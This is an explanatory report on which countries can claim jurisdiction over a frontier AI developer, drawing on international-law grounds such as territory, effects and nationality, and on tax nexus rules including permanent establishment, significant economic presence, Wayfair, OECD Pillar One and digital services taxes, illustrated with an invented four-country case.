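# Which country may regulate a frontier AI system? Tax law's answer to firms without physical presence, and rules based on compute, users and developer domicile

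## What does it mean to have jurisdiction over an AI system with no single location?

Jurisdiction is a country's authority over people, property and events. It determines whose safety law a factory must follow, whose courts can hear a complaint about it and whose inspectors can shut it. One country usually has all these powers over a factory, because the building, the workers and most of the people at risk are there. This is often not true of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a company in one country can build it on machines in a second and sell access to it in a hundred more. A government that wants the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities or report accidents must first show that its law applies to the developer, and then find a way to make the developer comply.

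Tax authorities faced a similar problem when firms began to earn large sums in countries where they had no permanent establishment, meaning a fixed place of business or a dependent agent. Tax treaties require one before a country may tax a foreign firm's business profits. A rule like this, which sets what connection to a country is enough for its law to apply, is called a nexus rule. A nexus rule for AI could use many different connections, because an AI system has many parts.

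### The parts of a system and where they are

To train a model, computers run an enormous number of calculations over data and adjust a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful answers. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both need compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. Several laws use the amount of computation in training to define a frontier model, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

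Every part of a frontier AI system has a physical location, but the parts are in different countries. No single part is the whole system, and the developer can move most of the parts.

A developer's home country is the country where it is incorporated or managed, and the two can differ. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Delaware as the state of incorporation and San Francisco as the address of the principal offices. Both are in the United States, so Anthropic has the same home country by either test, but a company can incorporate in one country and have its head office in another. Staff usually work near the company's offices, and they are harder to move than a registration because they have homes and families.

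A training data centre is a building with a large power supply, so it stays in one country, which lawyers call the host country. The developer can hold its next training run in a different host country, and the company that operates the data centre may also come from somewhere else. Training produces the model's weights, which are files that someone with access can copy to another continent over a network. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can then run the model. A developer may also rent inference servers in several countries and send each request to whichever country has spare capacity, usually without the user knowing which.

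Users are the part of an AI system that the developer cannot relocate, although it can refuse to serve a country. Finally, the model can harm people who never used it, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals attack with software the model helped to write. These people may live in countries where the developer offers no service, and nobody can identify them in advance.

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the AI industry into seven kinds of actor, including chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers and businesses that build applications on someone else's model. Each can be in a different country.

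### Making law, hearing cases and compelling obedience

Lawyers distinguish three kinds of jurisdiction. The usual definitions come from the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, a 2018 summary by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. The Restatement binds no country, but its passages on international law are meant to record custom, which is what states generally and consistently do because they believe the law obliges them to. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for "persons, property, or conduct", as quoted in Ryngaert (2021), *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, chiefly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority of a state to use "its power to compel compliance with law".

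A parliament prescribes when it requires safety tests for every model on sale to its residents. A judge adjudicates when hearing a claim against the developer, and officials enforce when they seize servers or the money in a bank account.

The three kinds of jurisdiction have different limits. Under the Restatement's Section 407, a state may prescribe rules only if it has a "genuine connection" with what it regulates, as Dodge, one of the Restatement's drafters, explains in *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law* (2018). Section 432 limits enforcement much more strictly, barring a state from enforcing its law on another state's territory without that state's consent. *Foreign Relations Law Restatements Cited* (American Law Institute, 2021) records that a US appeals court relied on this rule in a case about a Turkish security detail,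 noting that Turkey's agents have no authority to do police work inside the United States. Similarly, an AI regulator can write a rule that covers a data centre abroad but cannot send inspectors there without the host state's consent.

A government can sometimes obtain things held abroad through a company at home. In *United States v. Microsoft*, US authorities used a warrant to demand information stored in another country. Dodge argues that this was enforcement inside the United States because the order was addressed to a person there, and notes that no foreign government that filed a brief, including Ireland, described it differently. Dodge had a stake in the argument as a drafter, but these governments had the most reason to object, so their silence on this point is fairly good evidence for it. The same reasoning would let a government order a local company to produce records about a model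 it runs overseas.

Scholars disagree about how far international law limits the cases a country's courts may hear. Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018), in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*, hold that custom imposes almost no limits, apart from immunities such as those of foreign states. French courts accept cases because the plaintiff is French, and American courts accept them because the defendant was served during a brief visit. Other states decline to enforce the resulting judgments, but they do not protest that hearing such cases breaks international law. Ryngaert thinks international law at least potentially restrains courts, since a judge can intrude on another country's affairs as much as a legislature can.

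The difference matters little in practice to an AI developer, because on either view a foreign judgment has little effect until a country with power over the developer's assets agrees to enforce it. Ryngaert's other observation is more useful: a court need not apply its own country's law. Dutch judges heard claims against Shell over oil leaks in Nigeria and decided liability under Nigerian law. A developer's home courts could in principle do the same for people harmed abroad by its model.

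### A collision at sea

Nearly all modern argument about jurisdiction starts from a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* went on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch. A criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France objected that only French courts could try a French officer for what he did aboard a French ship, and the two governments took the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

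France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule allowing the prosecution. Turkey answered that it could prosecute as long as no rule forbade it. In September 1927 the judges split evenly, and Turkey won on the President's casting vote. The Court held that a state may not use its power "in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it. But it found that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to make laws and try cases at home about acts that took place abroad. The alleged negligence began on one ship and took effect on the other, and for this purpose the Court treated a ship like the territory of its flag state. Because the two halves of the offence were inseparable, both countries could deal with the whole incident, which the Court called concurrent jurisdiction.

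Turkey could arrest Demons because the *Lotus* sailed into a Turkish port. If the ship had gone to Marseille instead, Turkey would have had the same right to prosecute him but would not have had him in custody.

International lawyers have criticised the judgment ever since, and states reversed its result for collisions through treaties in 1952, 1958 and 1982. Under these treaties, only the state whose flag the accused's ship flies, or the accused's state of nationality, may prosecute after a collision on the high seas. Serdy (2026) defends the judgment's narrower reasoning about acts in one place that have effects in another. That reasoning reappeared in 2020, when an arbitral tribunal found that India and Italy both had jurisdiction over an incident in which people aboard an Italian merchant ship shot two Indian fishermen.

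Dodge and the other drafters conclude that state practice since 1927 no longer supports the broader idea that a state may regulate whatever no rule puts off limits, and that a state now has to show a genuine connection to what it regulates. A government that wants to regulate a foreign AI model therefore has to show such a connection, even if no rule prohibits it from regulating.

### The recognised grounds

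Territory is the oldest basis for jurisdiction. Section 408 of the Restatement, reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, covers "persons, property, and conduct within its territory". This includes a data centre, the engineers in an office and a training run. But contact with a territory is not necessarily enough. Ryngaert asks whether a dollar payment between two foreigners has a genuine connection to the United States merely because it clears through an American bank account. A user's request that passes through a server for a second or two raises the same doubt.

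Section 409 also lets a state regulate conduct elsewhere that "has a substantial effect within its territory". This applies the reasoning in *Lotus* to effects on land, and competition authorities have often relied on it. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), which Ryngaert discusses, the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to reinsurance companies in the United Kingdom because their agreements hurt insurers in the United States, although British regulators already supervised them.

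Nationality lets a state regulate its own people and companies wherever they act. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to data centres. A government can impose duties on a company headquartered at home for the machines it operates abroad. Under a related principle, called passive personality, a state can claim jurisdiction because the victim is its national. The judges in the 1927 Lotus case expressly left open whether that was enough by itself, but the US Restatement of Foreign Relations Law now lists it among the common bases for jurisdiction.

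The protective principle gives a state jurisdiction over foreigners who act abroad against its vital interests. Section 412, in H2O's *Protective Principle*, requires conduct "directed against the security of the state" or against a few other fundamental interests, with examples including espionage and counterfeiting the currency. An accident with an AI model fits this description poorly because nobody directed it at anyone. Deliberate misuse fits better, but the attacker's misuse alone does not make the developer's conduct meet the description.

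Governments stretch the principle. *Self-Protection in World Society* (2025), a note in the Yale Law Journal, describes a US citizen in Los Angeles who learned in 2020 that he was wanted under Hong Kong's new national security law, which applies to anyone anywhere. The note treats this as part of a long trend. A government could well make a similar claim over AI, and that claim would be open to the same objections.

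The last ground, universal jurisdiction, covers certain offences that all states have an interest in suppressing, regardless of who commits them or where. It has no obvious bearing on safety duties for AI developers.

These grounds overlap, and international law allows them to. As Serdy puts it, "jurisdiction is rarely exclusive". It is much less clear whether a state with a weaker link must give way. The previous Restatement, of 1987, stated that customary international law required each claim to be reasonable in light of other states' interests. The current one dropped this requirement because its drafters found that states do not weigh interests case by case as a matter of international law. Ryngaert had hoped the practice would grow, but agrees that it has not. He would still derive a duty of reasonableness from general principles such as proportionality and non-intervention, but a regulator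 could not count on a rival accepting that argument.

### Four countries and one developer

An invented example, the running case, shows how the grounds for jurisdiction apply to an AI company. A developer incorporated in Country A has $900 million in yearly revenue. It trained a model with 3×10^26 operations, three times the usual legal threshold, in a Country B data centre run by a company from Country D. In Country C it has 1.2 million daily users and $40 million in revenue, a little over 4% of its total, but no office, staff or server. Country C is a market country, meaning one where the model has users or customers. In a variant, the developer uses the model only inside the company, which is called internal deployment.

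| Country | Connection | Ground it could invoke | If the developer never releases the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The developer's incorporation | Nationality | Same ground |
| B | The training run and the data centre | Territory | Same ground |
| C | Users and revenue | Effects, perhaps territory | No users or revenue from this model; effects only if harm reaches the country |
| D | The data centre operator's nationality | Nationality, over the operator | Same ground |

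Country A can claim jurisdiction over the developer wherever it operates, including over the training run in Country B. If the staff work in Country A, it can also claim jurisdiction based on territory.

Country B has a strong claim to jurisdiction over what happened in the data centre, but a weaker claim over what came later. Once the training run is over and the weights have left, a conversation between a user in Country C and a server in another country has only a historical link with Country B, and it is debatable whether that link is genuine enough to support jurisdiction.

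Country D has no direct connection with the developer, but it can give orders to its own company, which can pass them on as conditions of service. Richardson and colleagues write that operators could keep records, check whether AI companies keep their promises about compute use, and enforce regulations. They also warn that a claim of jurisdiction is different from control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between governments.

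Country C can claim jurisdiction based on the model's effects there. Since 1.2 million people use the model every day, it should have little trouble showing that these effects are substantial. It might also argue that serving people in its territory counts as conduct there. If the model injures its citizens, Country C can also invoke passive personality. But the developer has nothing in the country to seize, much as if the *Lotus* had never come into port.

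Internal deployment changes most for Country C. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987) covered conduct that "has or is intended to have" a substantial effect in the country. The 2018 wording of Section 409 mentions only conduct that has one. The unreleased model could help its makers, or a thief who copied the weights, do serious damage in Country C, but until that happens there is no effect to point to. The older wording hardly helps, because a developer that keeps a model to itself does not intend any effect there. Country C's government would have to argue that a risk is already an effect, which neither text states.

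## How did tax law reach firms that had customers in a country but no premises?

In the running case, Country C has many users of a foreign developer's model, but the developer has no premises or staff there. Governments have argued since the 1990s about whether a country in this position may tax the foreign firm's profits. Most tax treaties still do not allow it to.

### The permanent establishment rule

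When a firm in one country earns money in another, both countries may want to tax the profit, and tax treaties divide the claims between them. *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, traces the requirement of a permanent establishment (PE) to 1928, when the League of Nations drew up model treaties for governments to copy. Negotiators now mostly work from the Model Tax Convention, first published in 1963 by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries.

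Article 5 of the Model defines a PE as a fixed place of business, such as a branch, factory or office, through which a firm carries on all or part of its business. A place that the firm uses only for preparatory or auxiliary work, such as advertising or collecting information, does not count. A firm can also have a PE through a dependent agent, a person or company that works for it in the country and habitually concludes contracts in its name. Using a broker who acts for many clients in the ordinary course of business does not create a PE, because the broker is independent.

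A country where a firm has a permanent establishment (PE) may tax only the profit that belongs to the PE, not all of the firm's local earnings. Tax lawyers use the term "attribution" for working out that profit.

Physical presence was a reasonable test for most of the twentieth century. A foreign manufacturer usually needed a warehouse, a shop or salesmen in a country to win many customers there. Firms with premises also relied on local roads, police and courts, which gave the government a reason to tax them. And a branch had accounts that tax inspectors could examine and property they could seize. Hebous and colleagues write that physical presence was a "plausible proxy for meaningful participation in a market". It is a poor proxy now that firms can sell advertising, software and cloud computing to a whole country from abroad.

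### Servers and websites

Internet commerce raised the question whether any part of an online business was a "place". In January 2001 the OECD (2001) announced that its members had agreed on an answer, which they added to the official commentary on the Model. A website cannot by itself be a PE, but a server can be if its functions are significant and form an essential or core part of the firm's business. Paying another company to host a website typically does not create a PE, and the hosting company is a dependent agent only in very unusual circumstances.

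The OECD's *Revised Draft on the Application of the Permanent Establishment Definition* (2000) distinguishes websites from servers. A website consists of software and data, so it has no premises or equipment that could be a place of business. A server is a machine with a location, so it can be a place of business for a firm that owns or leases it and runs it. A firm that only buys hosting usually has no control over the server. The server must also stay in one place long enough to count as fixed, which depends on whether the firm actually moves it, not on whether it could.

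The server's function also matters. If an online shop uses a server only to display its catalogue, the function is auxiliary and there is no PE. If the server concludes the contract, processes the payment and delivers a digital product, the shop is carrying on its core business there. The commentary does not require staff on site. Some countries had wanted that requirement, but others pointed out that automatic pumps can extract oil or gas without anyone present.

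Several countries objected during the drafting to treating a server as a permanent establishment (PE). They accepted that a vending machine could be a PE, because a vendor who moved it every week would soon lose its customers. But an online shop can move its server without any customer noticing. In their view, the shop carries on its business through its offices, warehouses and research facilities, and the server's location is irrelevant. The objection is strong, since a firm can gain or lose a PE just by moving a server. The United Kingdom still holds that a server cannot be a PE for a firm selling through a website, so the same equipment can be a PE in one country and not in another.

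Many commenters on the draft gave a different warning, that attributing profit to a server would be extremely difficult. The OECD working party replied that whether a PE existed had to be decided first. If attributing profit then proved difficult, that might be a reason to review the rules, but not to decide that no PE existed. The OECD faced the same difficulty fifteen years later, when it considered a rule that did not require a machine.

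### Google's Irish company

A dependent agent can create a PE even if the foreign firm has no premises of its own, and the French tax authorities tried to use this rule against Google. Google Ireland sold search advertising to French businesses, and staff of a sister company, Google France, advised the larger advertisers. The authorities argued that these staff were really selling the advertisements and that Google Ireland therefore had a PE in France.

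In *Société Google Ireland Limited* (2017), the Tribunal administratif de Paris agreed with half of the argument. Google France did this work exclusively for Google Ireland, which reimbursed all its costs and added an 8% margin. Because Google France therefore bore no financial risk, the tribunal found it legally and economically dependent. But the France–Ireland tax treaty also required the agent to have the power to conclude contracts in the foreign firm's name, and the written agreement between the two companies expressly denied Google France that power.

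The authorities tried to show that practice differed from the agreement. They produced internal documents about recruiting clients, online profiles in which employees described negotiating contracts, and a job advertisement for a business lawyer in Paris to draft and negotiate them. The tribunal accepted that some employees seemed to do more than the agreement provided for. However, no advertisement went online until Google Ireland had approved the order, and the tribunal treated this as decisive even if the approval was only a formal electronic countersignature. The French staff also did not set the price, which depended on an automated auction and the number of clicks. The tribunal cancelled €307.8 million in corporate taxes and surcharges for 2005 to 2010.

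An appeal court upheld this and four related judgments in April 2019, with more than €1.1 billion at stake in total, as the law firm McDermott explains in *Despite Appeals Win, Google Agrees To Eur 1B Settlement*. The court also found that Google Ireland had no fixed place of business at Google France's offices, because only Google France used them, to provide its own services. Google settled soon afterwards because it still faced a criminal investigation for tax evasion, which under French law was independent of the tax case, and the finance minister had appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Google Ireland paid a €500 million fine and €465 million in tax, and the minister withdrew the appeal. France thus obtained nearly €1 billion, mostly for later years, without establishing that Google Ireland had a PE.

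In a similar case, the Conseil d'État later overturned a 2018 ruling by the Paris appeal court that a French company was not a PE of the Irish firm Valueclick (later renamed Conversant). About €4.4 million in value added tax (VAT) and €1.6 million in corporate tax were at stake, according to VATupdate (2020). Duboille and Levit, in *Conseil d'Etat recharacterises the existence of a PE in the digital economy*, call the court's interpretation of "dependent agent" broad. The court found it sufficient that the French company habitually made decisions which the Irish firm merely approved. Under that interpretation, a formal countersignature in Dublin might not have protected Google.

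Governments had meanwhile agreed to change the treaty wording. Under the revised definition described by the OECD (2015), a parent company has a PE if a subsidiary's sales force habitually plays the principal role in winning contracts that the parent routinely concludes without material changes. Governments can add this wording to existing treaties through a multilateral convention in force since July 2018, but the new wording applies only where both countries choose it, and only to later years.

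None of this helps a country where the foreign firm has no employees. The French authorities could examine the work of staff at Valueclick's French company and search Google's Paris office. The definition still depends on where people and things are. The OECD's latest changes to its guidance on Article 5 deal with employees who work from home and the extraction of natural resources, according to EY's *OECD 2025 Update to the OECD Model Tax Convention* (2025).

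### Presence measured by revenue and users

The alternative was to count a firm's dealings with a country as a kind of presence, which the OECD's *Addressing the Tax Challenges of the Digital Economy* (2015) calls significant economic presence (SEP). A foreign firm would be taxable in a country if it had a purposeful and sustained interaction with the economy there through technology, even without premises.

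The starting point is gross revenue from remote sales to customers in the country. A government would set the threshold in its own currency, high enough to leave out cases that would yield little tax. It could add together the sales of related companies, so that a group could not avoid the threshold by splitting its business among them. The OECD named no figure but noted that the size of the market might be relevant.

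Revenue alone would not be enough. The government would also look for signs that the firm sought local customers, such as a local domain name, a website adapted to the country's language and culture, or prices in its currency. It could also measure monthly active users, contracts concluded online or the amount of data the firm collected from residents. A firm that sold through a localised site, where customers opened accounts and used local payment methods, would probably have an SEP. The OECD thought an SEP would be harder to find if a firm earned as much from the country by negotiating in person abroad and had only a passive website for information.

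The report acknowledges that these measures have weaknesses. Fake accounts, duplicate accounts and automated visitors distort a count of users. The volume of data a firm collects may be a poor guide to its profit, because the value of raw data is uncertain and volatile. The OECD did not recommend SEP. It expected the new PE wording and better VAT collection to deal with part of the problem, and left countries free to adopt SEP if they respected their treaties.

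The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive* (2018) put figures on the idea, under the name of significant digital presence. A firm supplying digital services would have a PE in an EU member state if, in a single tax period, it exceeded any one of three thresholds there:

- €7 million in revenue from digital services
- 100,000 users
- 3,000 contracts with business customers

The Commission set the revenue threshold high enough to cover the estimated cost of complying with another country's tax rules. It intended the user threshold to represent a similar amount of revenue, which implies an average of about €70 per user. The contract threshold is much lower because a business customer usually brings in more revenue than an individual.

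Under the proposal, a user is in a country if the person uses a device there to reach the service, as shown by the device's internet address or a more accurate method. The firm's worldwide revenue from the service is divided among countries in proportion to how often people in each one use it, wherever the paying customers are. A social network's advertising revenue is therefore assigned to the countries where its audience is, even if the advertisers are elsewhere.

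The Commission and the OECD would treat a free service differently. A firm with a million users in a country and no revenue from customers there would meet the Commission's user threshold but fail the OECD's test, whose basic element is that revenue.

Of the 21 national tax authorities that answered a survey, 14 preferred a digital presence rule to the other options. But a directive of this kind needs the agreement of every member state, and the member states never adopted the proposal.

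Hebous and colleagues list India, Indonesia, Colombia, Kenya, Nigeria and Slovakia as countries that have adopted, on their own, some form of nexus rule without physical presence. A firm meets India's test if it reaches either the revenue threshold or the threshold for interaction with users, which the country's 2021 rules set at 20 million rupees and 300,000 users. Colombia requires a firm both to meet a customer threshold and to interact deliberately and systematically with its market, which is closer to the OECD's design. Kenya and Nigeria also have significant economic presence (SEP) rules, but the way they collect the tax makes it resemble a tax on revenue.

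### From Quill to Wayfair

American states faced a similar problem with sales tax. The buyer pays this tax and the seller normally collects it, so a state loses money if it cannot make a distant seller collect it. In *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota* (1992), a case about a company that sold office supplies by mail order, the US Supreme Court held that a state could not require a seller to collect the tax unless the seller had a physical presence in the state. Online shops later benefited from the same rule.

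South Dakota passed a law that challenged *Quill*. The law applied to any seller that delivered more than $100,000 of goods and services into the state in a year, or made at least 200 separate sales there. Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, was one of the companies that objected. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Supreme Court overruled *Quill* by five votes to four and held that this amount of business created a sufficient connection with the state. Someone selling $5 downloads would reach the 200-sale threshold with $1,000 in revenue, one hundredth of the revenue threshold.

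*Wayfair* shows that a legal system can replace physical presence with a numerical test of economic activity. This was easier among US states than it is between countries, partly because one court could change the rule for every state, while a country that wants to change a tax treaty must persuade the other party. Sales tax is also simple to calculate, because it is a percentage of the price of each sale. Hebous and colleagues make the same point about VAT, which many countries already collect from foreign suppliers of digital services. Neither tax requires anyone to work out how much profit the seller made in a particular place.

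### How much profit belongs to a deemed presence?

A tax on profits requires a government to decide how much of a firm's profit to attribute to its presence in the country, and significant economic presence (SEP) rules have the most trouble with this step. Hebous and colleagues argue that a government can deem a firm present in its market and still find that little or none of the firm's profit is attributable to that presence.

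The reason is that tax authorities treat a PE as if it were a separate and independent firm, and estimate the profit such a firm would make given the functions it performs, the assets it uses and the risks it bears. This arm's-length approach works tolerably well for a factory or a sales office. But a firm with only an SEP has customers in the country while its engineers, machines and managers are elsewhere, and an independent business with no staff, assets or risks would not be expected to earn anything.

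In 2015 the OECD concluded that, without significant changes to the existing rules, no "meaningful income" could be attributed to the new nexus. The options it considered included treating automated systems, or even users, as performing functions in the country, and dividing the whole firm's profit by a formula. It did not pursue the formula, partly because a firm would then owe very different amounts depending on whether it operated through a significant economic presence, an ordinary permanent establishment or a local subsidiary.

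A government could also tax a presumed profit, calculated by subtracting a standard percentage for expenses from the firm's revenue from local customers. This is fairly easy to administer, and some countries have used similar methods for foreign insurers. But digital businesses have different costs from traditional ones, so a suitable percentage is hard to find, and the firm could owe tax on a profit it never made. The OECD suggested letting a firm rebut the presumption by showing that it had made a loss overall.

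The European Commission kept the arm's-length approach but changed what counted as a function. Collecting and processing users' data, displaying their content and selling advertising space through a website or app would count as significant activities of the local presence, even if no employee did them there. The usual method would be a profit split, which divides a firm's combined profit among the places that contributed to it. Possible measures of contribution included spending on research and marketing, the number of users and the data collected in each country.

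The Commission argued that users help create the value. Each new member of a social network makes it more useful to the others, and information about members lets the network charge more for advertising. This argument is plausible for a social network but less obvious for a service that people simply pay to use. The proposal also did not set how much weight users' contribution should have relative to research, which would determine how much tax each country received.

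Kenya and Nigeria largely avoided the question of how much profit to tax. Hebous and colleagues describe Kenya's 2024 tax as a nexus rule in form that works more like a tax on turnover. Nigeria combines a significant economic presence (SEP) rule with a final withholding tax, which the payer deducts from the payment before it leaves the country. Both approaches give the government a definite amount to collect, but a firm with thin margins pays as much as a very profitable one with the same sales, which a tax on net profit is supposed to prevent.

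### Where treaties block the new rules

Tax treaties are a second obstacle, and they apply before anyone calculates a profit. A parliament can add SEP to its domestic law, but a country whose treaties contain the ordinary PE rule has already promised its partners not to tax their firms' business profits on the basis of SEP. The domestic rule then has full effect only for firms from countries with which it has no treaty.

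The European Commission's proposal would have covered firms from outside the EU only if their country had no tax treaty with the member state concerned, or had a treaty with a similar digital presence rule. Between member states it would have overridden existing treaties, so France could have applied it to Google Ireland. France could not have applied it to a company selling directly from a non-EU country whose treaty with France kept the ordinary permanent establishment rule. The Commission recommended that member states renegotiate such treaties.

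Tax treaties are slow to renegotiate because each is a separate agreement between two countries, one of which usually stands to lose revenue. In 2021 the United Nations tax committee added an article to the UN model treaty, which developing countries often use. The article would let a country tax payments for automated digital services without treating the supplier as having a permanent establishment there. Hebous and colleagues report that no treaty in force yet contains it. Many governments have preferred digital services taxes, which they designed to fall outside tax treaties.

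### The tests in Country C

Under the ordinary PE rule, Country C cannot tax any of the developer's profit, and a website in the local language makes no difference.

The developer could create a permanent establishment by installing its own servers in Country C to run the model. Answering customers' requests is its core business, so the servers would probably qualify under the OECD commentary, though not under the British view. The developer could avoid creating one by continuing to answer requests from abroad.

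| Test | What Country C can show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent establishment | No premises, equipment, staff or agent | Not met |
| SEP as the OECD outlined it in 2015 | $40 million in revenue and 1.2 million daily users; local prices or a localised site would strengthen the case | Probably met, depending on the threshold chosen |
| The Commission's 2018 thresholds | At least twelve times the required number of users | Met |

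The Commission's revenue threshold would lead to the same result if all the developer's revenue came from digital services. The developer earns $900 million worldwide, so its revenue from Country C would exceed €7 million if the country accounted for about 1% of all use of the service.

Passing either SEP test does not settle how much a country may tax. Suppose the developer makes a worldwide profit of $180 million, or 20% of revenue, does all its research in Country A, and has 4% of its users in Country C. The percentages in the following calculations are invented, except for the 8% margin, which is what Google Ireland paid.

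| Attribution method | Profit taxable in Country C |
|---|---|
| Existing rules, with no activity in the country | Close to zero |
| Existing rules, if the developer opens a marketing office that costs $2 million a year and earns an 8% margin | $160,000 |
| Profit split, with half the weight on research and half on users | $3.6 million |
| Presumed profit of 20% of local revenue | $8 million |

The developer has the same customers and sales in every row. If it made a loss, Country C would have no profit to tax under the profit split, but the presumed profit would still be $8 million unless the law allowed the developer to rebut that figure. If Countries A and C had an ordinary tax treaty, Country C could not use SEP to tax the developer's profit under any of these methods.

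## Why did countries fail to agree on the new tax rules?

Market countries would have had to renegotiate their tax treaties one at a time to tax foreign firms' profits on a new basis, so governments tried to agree on one change for everybody. By 2021, more than 135 of them had accepted a two-part plan, according to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai 2026). They negotiated it in the Inclusive Framework, a forum that the OECD runs for members and non-members. Pillar Two is a global minimum tax of 15%. Pillar One was meant to let market countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinational groups, even those with no premises there, but it has never taken effect.

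### How Amount A works

Pillar One would reallocate profit that negotiators call Amount A. It would apply a formula to the accounts of the whole group, so nobody would have to decide how much profit a firm without local staff made in a particular country. That decision is the main difficulty with significant economic presence (SEP) rules.

The rules cover a group if its revenue exceeds €20 billion a year and its profit before tax exceeds 10% of revenue. Mining, oil and gas extraction and regulated financial services are exempt. Profit up to 10% of revenue stays with the countries that tax it now. A quarter of the profit above that goes to market countries, in proportion to the group's sales in each.

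Suppose a group has revenue of €30 billion and profit of €6 billion. Its profit exceeds 10% of revenue by €3 billion. Market countries may tax a quarter of that excess, €750 million, and a country with 8% of the group's sales may tax €60 million. At a corporate tax rate of 25%, that country would collect €15 million.

A market country's share shrinks if the group already makes high profits there through a local subsidiary, since the country can tax those profits under the old rules. Countries where the group reports its highest profits lose revenue, because they must give the group relief for the reallocated amount so that it is not taxed twice.

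### Would an AI developer qualify?

Some groups that build frontier models easily meet both conditions. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had an operating margin of about 32% on revenue of $350 billion in 2024. Most of that revenue came from advertising, but Amount A is normally calculated from the whole group's profit, so a market country would get a share whether or not Google's AI models were profitable.

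By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell AI, both lost money in 2025, and each had less than €20 billion in revenue. Fast growth can raise revenue past the threshold, but the profit condition takes longer to meet. A group new to the scheme must have a profit margin above 10% in the current year, in at least two of the previous four years, and on average over all five. A developer that first passed 10% in 2026 could therefore not enter before 2028, and earlier losses could keep it out longer.

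The developer in the running case earns $900 million a year, less than a twentieth of the revenue threshold, so Country C would get nothing from it under Amount A, no matter how many of the country's residents used the model.

### The American veto

Amount A needs a multilateral convention to override the existing treaties, and the OECD published a text in October 2023. It would enter into force only after ratification by at least 30 countries that together hold at least 600 of 999 points. The convention assigns each country points roughly according to how many of the affected groups have their headquarters there. The United States has 486 points and all other countries together have 513, so the convention cannot enter into force without the United States.

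This rule made sense because if the countries where the groups are based stayed out, they would keep taxing the same profits, and the groups would pay twice. But it also made the plan depend on the US Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority and therefore votes from both parties.

Governments missed their target of signing the convention by June 2024. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it. In July 2026, Hebous and colleagues described Pillar One as "in limbo" and thought it was uncertain whether enough countries would ever adopt it.

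Other countries also had limited reasons to fight for Amount A. Hebous and colleagues cite an IMF estimate that it would cover fewer than 100 groups and less than 2% of global profits. In return, governments would have to abolish their digital services taxes (DSTs), which are taxes on revenue, and promise not to introduce new ones. In the worked example, the country collects €15 million from Amount A. A 3% DST would raise €72 million if it covered all of the group's €2.4 billion of local sales. For a group that sells medicines or phones, Amount A would raise more, because a DST would not apply to those sales.

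### Taxing revenue instead

A digital services tax (DST) applies to gross revenue from specified services, usually online advertising and online marketplaces. DSTs spread because governments grew tired of waiting for an international agreement. The United Kingdom and several others said their DSTs were temporary until an agreement was reached.

The location of users usually determines which country can collect the tax, so a country where people see an advertisement can tax the platform's revenue from it, even if the advertiser and the platform are both elsewhere.

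High thresholds limit digital services taxes to very large groups. The British tax of 2% applies only to groups with at least £500 million in worldwide revenue from the covered services and more than £25 million from British users. In the 2020–21 tax year, 18 groups paid it, and five paid about 90% of the total. In most countries that have these taxes, they raise less than 0.1% of tax revenue, according to Hebous and colleagues.

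A 3% digital services tax takes 10% of the profit of a firm that makes 30% on its sales, and 60% of the profit of a firm that makes 5%. A firm making a loss still has to pay it. If one business sells a taxed service to another, the buyer gets no credit for the tax included in the price, though it would under VAT.

### Who bears the cost

Governments introduced DSTs to tax the profits of foreign firms, but a firm can pass the cost on to local customers by raising its prices. Hebous and colleagues looked for signs of this in trade data for 2005 to 2023. They measured how imports of digital services changed relative to imports of other services after a country adopted a DST, and compared this with the change in countries that had not adopted one. Digital imports fell relative to other services by a statistically significant amount, as one would expect if the taxes made foreign digital services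 more expensive for local buyers. But the researchers call the evidence "suggestive", because a fall in imports does not show how much of the tax firms and customers each paid.

Prices give more direct evidence of who bears the tax. Google adds a surcharge of 5% to advertising bills in Austria and 2% in the United Kingdom, matching those countries' tax rates. Advertisers may not bear the whole cost, however, since they can lower their bids in Google's auctions. A study of Amazon by Langenmayr and Muddasani, cited by Hebous and colleagues, found that the cost of Amazon's DST fees in four European countries fell largely on the independent sellers on its site and, through them, on shoppers. Before France introduced its tax, one assessment predicted that consumers would bear about 55% of the cost, businesses using the platforms 40% and the large internet companies 5%.

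In theory, a platform's owners could instead bear the cost of a tax set as a percentage of revenue. If serving one more user costs the platform almost nothing, the price that earns it the most revenue also earns it the most profit, so the tax gives it no reason to change its prices. Hebous and colleagues note that this depends on the assumptions and may fail when platforms compete. The argument is also less convincing for AI, because a developer needs chips and electricity to answer every request.

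### Fair tax or discrimination?

Supporters of DSTs argue that companies that earn large sums from a country's residents should pay some tax there, as local businesses do. *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* (Kitson, 2026) reports that some EU diplomats think large technology companies benefit enormously from the single market and pay too little tax. DST laws do not mention nationality and generally apply to both domestic and foreign firms.

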